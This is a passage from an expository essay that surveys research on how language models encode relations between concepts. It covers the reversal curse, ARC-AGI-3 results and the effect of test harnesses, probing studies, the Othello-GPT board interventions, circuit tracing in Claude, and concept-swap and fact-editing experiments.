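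Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the company may have trained it not to reveal personal information. However, models without such privacy training showed the same asymmetry.

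The models could recall a stored fact in the direction they had learned it but had trouble recalling it in reverse, much as an English-to-French dictionary makes it easy to find the French for "horse" but very slow to find the English for "cheval". They could reverse a sentence if it was in the prompt, so they had the general link between "A is B" and "B is A" but did not apply it to what they had stored. People have similar but milder trouble reciting the alphabet backwards.

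Later researchers mostly blamed word order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare even in very large text collections, so a model may see them in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words reversed but names left intact, as in "*Abyssal Melodies* of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". This made the models much better at answering reversed questions. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a different fine-tuning method raised the accuracy of Llama models on one task by about 70 percentage points.

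*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) distinguished between two possible causes of reversal failures by training models on artificial facts whose relations the researchers controlled. It attributes the failures to a bias towards the order seen in training rather than to a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy became nearly the same in both directions. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes that a model forms one representation of Uriah Hawthorne when it reads his name and another when it has to predict his name, and fails to connect the two. Transformers could learn to reverse facts when the researchers supplied the inputs as abstract concepts. On either explanation, a model can learn what "composer of" means and still store facts in a form that it can use in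 only one direction.

An improved score after these cures is ambiguous. A model that has seen a fact in both orders may have learned that the two sentences are equivalent, or it may just have stored two one-way entries instead of one. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to teach models the general rule. By changing the training data, they raised a small model's success on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50%, and they proved that even a single-layer transformer can overcome the curse. Their results count against the view that the curse is a fundamental limit of such models.

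### Finding a relation that nobody has stated

A model asked any question about haikus or celebrities may have already read something very like the answer. ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, avoids this as far as possible by requiring the solver to find a new relation during the test. In the first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions.

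In ARC-AGI-3, a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player has to work out which squares form objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. To set this human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

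There are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible screens, or about 10⁴⁹³², far more than the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations in Block's table. Most of these screens would never occur in a game, so the number alone does not rule out stored answers. More importantly, the main scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps separate from the public ones, though developers may still have trained their models on similar games.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under more favourable ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the favourable conditions, at its highest reasoning setting,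 it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The March scores therefore no longer support the conclusion that language models cannot discover new relations.

The two conditions differ in the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, features designed by the model's developer also preserve its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both, so the November scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

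A model's score can depend as much on the test harness as on the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With a harness that kept it, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99% on the public games with models that had done far worse in ARC Prize's tests, though ARC Prize has not verified these scores.

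A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot find the relations, since it may have found them and lost its notes. If a model gets a high score only with a harness that tells it to write and test a program, the whole system has found the game's rules, but it is less clear how much credit the model deserves. The same question arises in the debate about the Chinese Room.

Some recent results suggest that finding a rule involves more than one ability. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the third. It could usually infer a rule from examples it was given, but almost never succeeded in games where it had to act to get the evidence. The score does not show whether this is because it explores badly, forgets what it has seen or cannot tell what the goal is.

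ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games also provide little evidence about concepts such as "bachelor", whose links people learn over years of using the word. But they weaken the argument that a language model can only repeat relations that people have put into words.

### Equal scores from different processes

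Astra's notes on the games are unusually informative about how it played. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it recorded their lengths and which control changed each one, and it wrote plans such as extending one mechanism before retracting another. These notes look like explicit relational structure, but they are also part of the model's output, and a player can write down good rules without using them to choose its moves. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave Astra its best scores, also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Researchers could test whether Astra relied on a note by changing it and checking whether the next moves changed accordingly, much as others edit a fact stored inside a model and look for changes in related answers.

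The same problem arises with much simpler programs. Suppose one program recognises haikus by counting syllables, a second accepts any three short lines, and a third has a list of famous haikus. If the test consists of famous haikus and limericks, all three will get full marks. A text with lines of five, eight and five syllables will expose the second program, and a new haiku will expose the third. A tester can exclude more shortcuts in this way, but only those she has thought of. If a model relies on another shortcut that works for all her examples, its answers will match those of the program that counts syllables.

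## Observational studies of how models arrange concepts internally

Researchers can examine a language model's activations instead of its answers to find out whether it connects two concepts. Activations are lists of numbers, so researchers must first decide what numerical pattern would count as a connection.

### How numbers can encode a relation

Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers each, and that it represented four concepts like this:

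| Concept | Activation | Cosine with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 3, 0) | 1 |
| wolf | (4, 3, 1) | 0.98 |
| animal | (4, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| cat | (4, 0, 3) | 0.64 |

Nearness reflects similarity well here, since "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "cat". But the cosine between "dog" and "animal" is 0.80 in either direction, so nearness is a poor measure of inclusion because it doesn't show which category contains the other.

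The arrangement of directions does capture inclusion. All four activations begin with 4, and the kinds of animal differ only in the other two numbers, at right angles to the direction of "animal". "Dog" contains all of "animal", because the part of "dog" along the "animal" direction has a length of 4, the full length of "animal". The reverse is not true, since the part of "animal" along the "dog" direction has a length of only 3.2, while "dog" has a length of 5.

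A model may encode a relation such as "capital of" as a *linear map*, a single rule that multiplies a city's activations by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get the activations for its country. With two numbers per city, Paris might be (1, 2), Madrid (2, 1) and Rome (3, 3). A rule that doubles the first number and adds 1, and subtracts 1 from the second, gives (3, 1), (5, 0) and (7, 2). If these are the activations for France, Spain and Italy, the model seems to encode the relation.

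A linear map in two dimensions has six adjustable numbers, enough to map these three cities to any three points. Someone who mistakenly paired Paris with Italy and Rome with France would still find a map that fits. A fourth pair can test the map. If Lisbon is at (0, 4), Portugal should be at (1, 3). Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a linear map can fit almost any 4,097 pairs perfectly, even if the pairs are unrelated. A good fit is therefore little evidence of a real relationship unless the map also works for pairs that the researchers left out when fitting it.

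Early studies often chose subjects whose correct arrangement people already knew. Abdou and colleagues compared colour words with a standard map of colours. Beckmann and Queloz report that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) found directions for latitude, longitude and periods of history in Llama 2. Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2024) studied many other kinds of relations and showed that one linear map can approximate fairly well how a model gets from a musician to an instrument, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet.

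### Kinds and their members

The most detailed evidence about inclusion comes from Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used five hierarchies, covering places, people, organisations, living things and research topics. One branch leads from Cairo to Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. They tested four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and kept only the relations that a model got right in multiple-choice questions.

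For each level of a hierarchy, the researchers measured how the model's representation of the parent changed when they slightly changed its representation of the child. They averaged these measurements into a linear map. Because the map comes from the model's computation, it is less able to fit unrelated pairs. They then inverted the map to find a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", and assigned each child to the parent whose direction matched it best. For places, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

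In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 72% of living things, 68% of places and 52% of research topics. A simpler method, which used the average activation of a parent's children as its direction, found between 29% and 47%. In one case, the maps correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but placed cetaceans among the fish. Each level had its own map, so nothing forced the levels to agree. Since the researchers had removed relations that the model got wrong, the mistake probably lies in the maps and not in the model's knowledge of dolphins.

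The linear maps worked best when the researchers restricted them to 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. These dimensions differed between hierarchies, so the models do not seem to represent "is a kind of" in one general place. Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies nevertheless have similar shapes. On their measure, the average distance between the shapes of two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a collection of nouns from ordinary text. But only the hierarchy vectors had gone through the linear maps, which may account for part of the difference.

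### Relations that nearness hides

Nearness may also fail to distinguish opposites such as "happy" and "sad" from synonyms. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested this with 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put the words into sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained a linear probe to identify the relation from the activations. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer.

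| Relation | Pythia (70 million weights) | GPT-2 (124 million) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More specific | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| More general | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Same meaning | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Llama's activations separate pairs such as "happy" and "sad" almost perfectly, but cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms from opposites after the first layer. Someone using cosine similarity alone would therefore wrongly conclude that Llama doesn't distinguish the two words.

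The probe was less accurate at identifying the direction of a relation. When Diera and Scherp swapped the two words in each sentence and changed the correct label to match, the probe's accuracy in Llama fell from 89% to 65% for pairs labelled "more specific" and from 88% to 81% for those labelled "more general". They conclude that models represent the two directions unequally. However, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which may have obscured information the model had about word order.

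Other relations connect concepts as different as a phrase about water and a number. Boiling water goes with 100 °C, for example, and icy water with 1 °C. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for such relations without fitting any map. They made a vector for each of 18 descriptions of water and for each temperature, then calculated the change from one vector to another within each group, such as from icy to boiling water or from 1 °C to 100 °C. If the two groups have the same arrangement, similar changes among the water vectors should correspond to similar changes among the temperature vectors.

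In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers matched the water words with temperatures at random, the average correlation was 0.31, and at most one random matching in 5,000 did as well as the correct one. The random average was well above zero because the changes from icy to boiling and from cold to boiling share an endpoint, which makes them similar under any matching. Corresponding changes in the two groups pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, so the model did not have a single direction for "warmer".

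Cowley and colleagues found similar matches for three metaphors: arguments as war, ideas as food and importance as size. They used only texts in which "attack" meant an armed assault and "digest" meant what the body does to food. Two models with 32 billion weights gave consistent results. The evidence for ideas as food is weaker, because at one layer of Gemma the match was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed a single unreliable pair. Only two of ten pairs of professions matched, even though a doctor, patient and clinic clearly correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. The researchers suspect that the professions were too similar in other respects for their method to isolate these roles.

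Newman's objection is weaker here because Cowley and colleagues chose the pairs in advance and measured both groups the same way. But they acknowledge they did not show that the model uses the match.

A concept's position also depends on its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied this in 23 models from six families. They recorded the activation for a word after the neutral phrase "Thinking of the following concept", then measured how far and in what direction it moved when the phrase instead mentioned the word's sensory properties, the feelings it evokes or another aspect of it. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours moved less. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation.

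The movements nevertheless followed a similar pattern in several models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved similarly in a second model. These predictions were consistently better than ones made with shuffled weights. The result supports Block's suggestion that we can compare concepts by degrees of similarity between whole patterns, since the models had a similar pattern without the same coordinates. The result is weaker evidence that the pattern matches the world, because the models learned from similar text.

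### What probes and sparse autoencoders can get wrong

Sakata and colleagues' results illustrate why a successful probe is only correlational evidence. Maps built from one hierarchy often still identified the right parents in another. They then moved a child's activation away from its parent's direction and towards another parent's. This often changed the model's answer when the directions came from the same hierarchy, but it worked much less often, and in some cases almost never, when they came from a different one. Even within a hierarchy, the two results could differ greatly. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for 80% of living things, but moving the activation succeeded only 12% of the time. The model may use the same information in a form that a linear map does not capture.

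A probe can also succeed because the task is too easy. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence, using only the model's activation for that sentence. For "Yesterday, we watched a movie", the probe had to predict what the model would answer if asked for the tense. The researchers also asked which language a sentence was in, whether it was true and whether it expressed an opinion. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and compared each probe with one trained on shuffled activations.

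The probes scored about 0.9 or higher for tense and truth in both models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For language they scored 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma, which was trained mostly on English. The researchers needed further checks because Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every sentence on the question about opinions, so a probe could have come close to its probabilities while ignoring the activations. Llama's answers to that question varied more but were slightly less accurate than always choosing the most common label. The probe still scored 0.88 because it predicted Llama's answers, whether or not they were right.

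Diera and Scherp's work with sparse autoencoders has a related problem. They selected the features that most influenced their probe and added them to the activations for unrelated words. In Llama, this made the probe predict the chosen relation 66 to 79 percentage points more often. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But because the researchers had selected the features for their influence on the probe, this result mainly confirms that the selection worked. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the features changed the model's own output.

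Training an autoencoder to use few features can also hide the fact that one category includes another. In the table of animals, an autoencoder could rebuild "dog" either as 4 units of an "animal" feature plus 3 units of a feature for whatever distinguishes dogs, or as 5 units of a single "dog" feature. If the penalty is the total strength of the features, it is 7 for the first option and 5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The "animal" feature would then stay inactive for dogs, an effect called *absorption*, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent dogs as animals. An autoencoder with more features available may also split "dog" into separate features for different breeds.

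Lists of features may miss other relations too. Cowley and colleagues found that "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features, even though the two concepts occupied corresponding places in their groups.

### How a layer recalls a linked feature

Studies of geometry describe where concepts lie, but they do not explain how a model gets from one to another. A transformer alternates between two types of layer. Attention layers copy information from one token's representation to another's. *MLP layers* (short for multi-layer perceptron), which hold more than two thirds of the weights, then process each token separately. Beckmann and Queloz use the Golden Gate Bridge to explain how an MLP layer recalls a fact. In a simplified version, with one unit for each feature, the steps are:

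1. An attention layer copies the feature for "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", which already has a feature for bridges.
2. A unit in the MLP layer adds the strengths of the two features and subtracts a threshold. If each feature has a strength of 1 and the threshold is 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the unit becomes active. For the Brooklyn Bridge, the result is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the unit stays inactive.
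3. The active unit adds other features to the token's representation, in proportion to its outgoing weights. These might be 0.9 for "in San Francisco", 1.0 for "completed in 1937" and 0.8 for "designed by Joseph Strauss".
4. Later attention layers can copy "in San Francisco" to the token where the model needs it to predict the next word.

The layer adds to the representation without replacing what is there, so the feature for the bridge remains available. If we leave out constants such as the threshold, the whole layer computes

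output = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the incoming activation, kᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i and vᵢ its outgoing weights. The function φ removes or reduces weak matches. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that this is almost the same formula as for a memory that compares a query with stored keys and returns the corresponding values. "Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that researchers can interpret these memories almost as well as they can the features of a sparse autoencoder.

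In a real model, a feature is usually spread over many units. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) argues that the mechanism still works, because the weights can associate one direction with another just as they associate one unit with another. Weights can also be negative, so the bridge's feature can weaken "in Los Angeles". Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year 1900 might block the recall of "in San Francisco", since the bridge did not exist yet, but they know of no test of this.

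### A network built from lookups

The model looks up the step from the bridge to San Francisco rather than working it out. The link depends on weights set in training, and different weights would put the bridge in Los Angeles just as easily. Beckmann and Queloz think that the same mechanism connects "cat" with "mammal", a link that is part of the concept of a cat. If they are right, a model stores the links that the relational claim requires the same way it stores isolated facts.

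A single lookup adds very little relational structure, but one lookup can provide the input for another. Suppose one layer adds the information that a bridge is in San Francisco, and a later layer associates San Francisco with California. The model can then place the bridge in California even if no weight connects the two directly. The person with Levesque's Book B likewise uses one small table many times. But if the link from San Francisco to California were only in an earlier layer, the model would recall the city too late to use that link.

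A weight that leads from the bridge to San Francisco does not lead back, which fits the finding that models often could not reverse the facts they had learned. But a model that could reverse facts might still only be looking them up. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that one MLP layer can store facts made up of a subject, a relation and an answer, and recover any one of the three from the other two. Given *Abyssal Melodies* and "composer", it would return Uriah Hawthorne, and given Hawthorne and "composer", it would return *Abyssal Melodies*. The construction is close to a lookup table. It uses three units for every possible pair of subject and answer, so 100 subjects and 50 answers require 15,000 units.

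Unlike earlier hand-built layers, trained models come close to the theoretical limit on how many facts a given number of weights can hold, according to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026). The paper describes a way to calculate a layer's weights that also reaches this limit and works inside a transformer. As a proof of concept, the researchers changed the facts that a transformer recalled by replacing its MLP layer. In this experiment, the MLP layer stored the facts and the rest of the transformer used them.

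## Intervention studies of whether models use the relations they encode

Researchers showed that a transformer relied on an MLP layer to recall facts by replacing the layer, after which the model recalled different facts. Observation alone cannot show this, because a model may not use everything that a probe finds. Suppose a model reads a story about a bachelor called Tom and answers that Tom has no wife. If researchers replace the activations for "bachelor" with those for "husband" and the model now answers that Tom has a wife, its answer depended on the activations they replaced.

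The answers also have to change in the right way. The answer about whether Tom has a wife should change to yes, but the answer about his age should stay the same. Almost any large disturbance will alter a model's output, so the evidence for a link depends on which answers change and which do not.

### Steering with one feature

By this standard, the best-known intervention is fairly weak. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model claimed to be the bridge. The version that Anthropic briefly opened to the public kept returning to the bridge whatever the subject. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature, and that the feature helps cause talk of the bridge rather than just accompanying it.

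The model's answer mentioned the bridge's orange colour, towers and cables, which is some evidence that the strengthened feature is linked to related information. But the main effect was that the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, which does not follow from any fact about the bridge. A better test would make a change whose consequences are known exactly.

### A board that nobody described

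Board games allow such a test because their rules determine what follows from any change. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black, since a disc may have changed colour several times.

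The model Othello-GPT was trained to predict a legal next move from lists of moves alone. It had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and no information about which squares were neighbours or even that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On the excluded games, the new model predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Some positions in those games can also arise from other openings, but the model receives only moves as input, and none of these move sequences were in its training data.

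Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network, non-linear probes were wrong about 25% of the time, which suggests that their accuracy on the trained model was not just due to the probes working out the board themselves.

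For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers otherwise restored some of the original position. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, counting each illegal move and each missing legal move as an error. A wrong choice therefore counted as two errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, or about one wrong choice in every 17 boards. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards.

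In another thousand cases, the altered board could not have arisen in any legal game, yet the model still averaged only 0.06 errors. No game in its training led to these boards, so it can't have learned a list of moves for them and must have been applying something general to the board encoded in its activations.

The researchers also changed the squares one at a time to see how each affected the probability of a particular move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal mattered most. In a second model, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting the choices of players who were trying to win.

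### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT mainly represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. This makes the task simpler, because the same rule for legal moves works for both players.

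A little arithmetic explains why a linear probe misses the colours. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = m × t.

A disc is black if m and t are both +1 or both −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and t is high in these two cases and low in the other two. A linear probe for colour will therefore do badly even if the activations contain m and t. Linear probes for colour were at most 75% accurate, but those for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

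Nanda and colleagues used these directions to edit the board by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. This worked about as well as the more complicated method, and it could also remove a disc.

| Method | Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | A disc changes colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Small steps | A disc changes colour, giving an impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
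| Added vector | A disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Added vector | A disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Added vector | A change after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer of the model than the correct board. The two-step summary that later researchers often give is therefore incomplete. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), for example, describes the model as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. In the second half of the game, fewer squares are empty than filled, and as the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move. The model may therefore predict legal moves from simpler cues, such as whether a square is empty and what surrounds it.

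The last row of the table shows that edits to the board still changed the model's predictions late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model either has several mechanisms or makes a rough prediction in its early layers and uses the board to correct it later. They also suspect that it memorised some of the first few moves, since there are a limited number of ways to open a game. If so, the same small network resembles LOOK-UP at the start of the game and is closer to EQUATION in the middle.

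Other models also seem to encode the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Probing recovered the board layout from all seven, with accuracies of up to 99%, but this doesn't show that they all use the board as Othello-GPT does.

### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions in natural language have steps that researchers can check. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

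The researchers first built a replacement for the model's MLP layers out of 30 million features that were easier to interpret. They traced which features affected which others, and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" led to "Austin". Because the diagram described the replacement, they tested it by intervening on the original model.

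Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but barely affected those that prompt the model to name a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features instead, it wrote something other than a capital. The two parts of the question therefore had separate effects, which would be surprising if the model had stored the sentence as a whole.

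They then changed the intermediate step, the state. They took the features for California from the same question asked about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original question and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned Dallas, so the model must have had a link from the state to its capital that did not depend on the city.

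Lindsey and colleagues also report that a direct shortcut operates alongside the two steps. The shortcut would be easy to learn, since Dallas and Austin presumably appear together in many texts about Texas. The swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because a strong enough intervention could outweigh it. The model may reach "Austin" by both routes at once, so it may be a mistake to classify even a single answer as either reasoning or recall.

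The researchers present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common they are. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### One representation, several uses

A person who learns that her neighbour comes from France can use this to guess his language, his country's capital and the continent he grew up on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) tests whether one representation in a model can serve several purposes in this way. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

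For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later on, when averaged over a thousand texts. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchanged the amounts of their directions. If an activation consists of

5 × spider + 1 × ant + everything else,

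it becomes

1 × spider + 5 × ant + everything else.

The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8 before this swap and 6 after it, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

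The researchers compared swaps of the animals with swaps of the answers to test whether the direction for "ant" simply contains some of the direction for "6". The animal swaps had to come earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number of legs.

The researchers also tested directions found by more ordinary probing. They split each direction into a small part that the word directions could account for, which held 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the small part fixed. Most of a direction found by probing may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its next step.

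The researchers tested several uses of a concept by making the same swap, France to China, on different questions. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and numbers, asking four kinds of question about each. The swap produced the right answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was weak before the swap, perhaps because the model was representing that concept in some other form.

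In other tasks the swap had no effect. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
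| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model thus had more than one representation of the language. It used one to answer questions about Spanish and something else to keep writing in Spanish. The researchers found a similar result with line lengths. The model could break lines in the right place without any sign of a number among its word directions. When the researchers asked how long a line was, a number appeared there, and changing it changed the answer. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how people adjust their posture without noticing but can deliberately plan where to go shopping.

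This division complicates the idea that a model either has a conceptual role or lacks it. A concept's role includes what someone can say about the concept and what she can do with it, and in a model these may depend on different internal states. That could explain why GPT-4o described a rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote a verse that broke it, though this is only a guess.

When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of this intervention. These directions seem to matter most when the model has to pass the result of one step to another. The researchers acknowledge that their method lists concepts without showing how they fit together. For example, it can find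 "spider", "legs" and "eight" in an activation without showing that the spider has eight legs.

An ordinary database would also pass the test with France and China. Suppose it has a row for each country, with columns for capital, language and continent. Reading China's row instead of France's would change all three answers. The swaps are strong evidence against anything like Block's table, in which no two conversations share an entry, but they don't rule out a well-organised store of separate facts.

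### Changing a fact instead of choosing another

Swapping France for China changes which facts a model uses without changing the facts themselves. Other researchers edit a model's weights to replace a single fact, then ask the model about the consequences of the new fact. For example, they might edit a model so that it places the Golden Gate Bridge in Seattle.

| Question after the edit | If the model stores each fact separately | If the model derives facts from one another |
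|---|---|---|
| Which city is the bridge in? | Seattle | Seattle |
| Which state is it in? | California | Washington |
| Is it in the same city as the Space Needle? | No | Yes |
| When did it open? | 1937 | 1937 |

Only the middle two questions distinguish between the possibilities. The last one tests whether the edit has damaged all of the model's information about the bridge.

Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2023, with about 5,000 edits. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for example, the model should also identify Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The leading editing methods of the time could insert the new fact but did not consistently update the related facts. A much simpler method, stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged, did best.

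The simple method's success suggests that the models often had the general link between parents and siblings but did not apply it to the facts they had stored, as with the reversal curse. These results favour the view that models from 2023 stored many related facts separately.

These results don't show that the facts were unconnected before the edit. A model is trained on some texts that place the bridge in San Francisco and others that place it in California, and it may store both facts even if it could derive one from the other. Editing the first then leaves the second in place. Similarly, breaking the link from Dallas to Texas would not remove a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The edit may also be in a later layer than the one that would have used the new fact.

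People are not perfectly consistent either. Someone who hears that a friend has moved from London to Edinburgh may still suggest meeting for lunch on the Thames. We would not conclude that she has no idea how cities relate to rivers, because she would correct herself if somebody pointed out the mistake. A fairer test of a model would therefore include whether it detects the conflict when given a chance to reason about it, as well as whether its first answer is right.

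### The jet stream in a climate model

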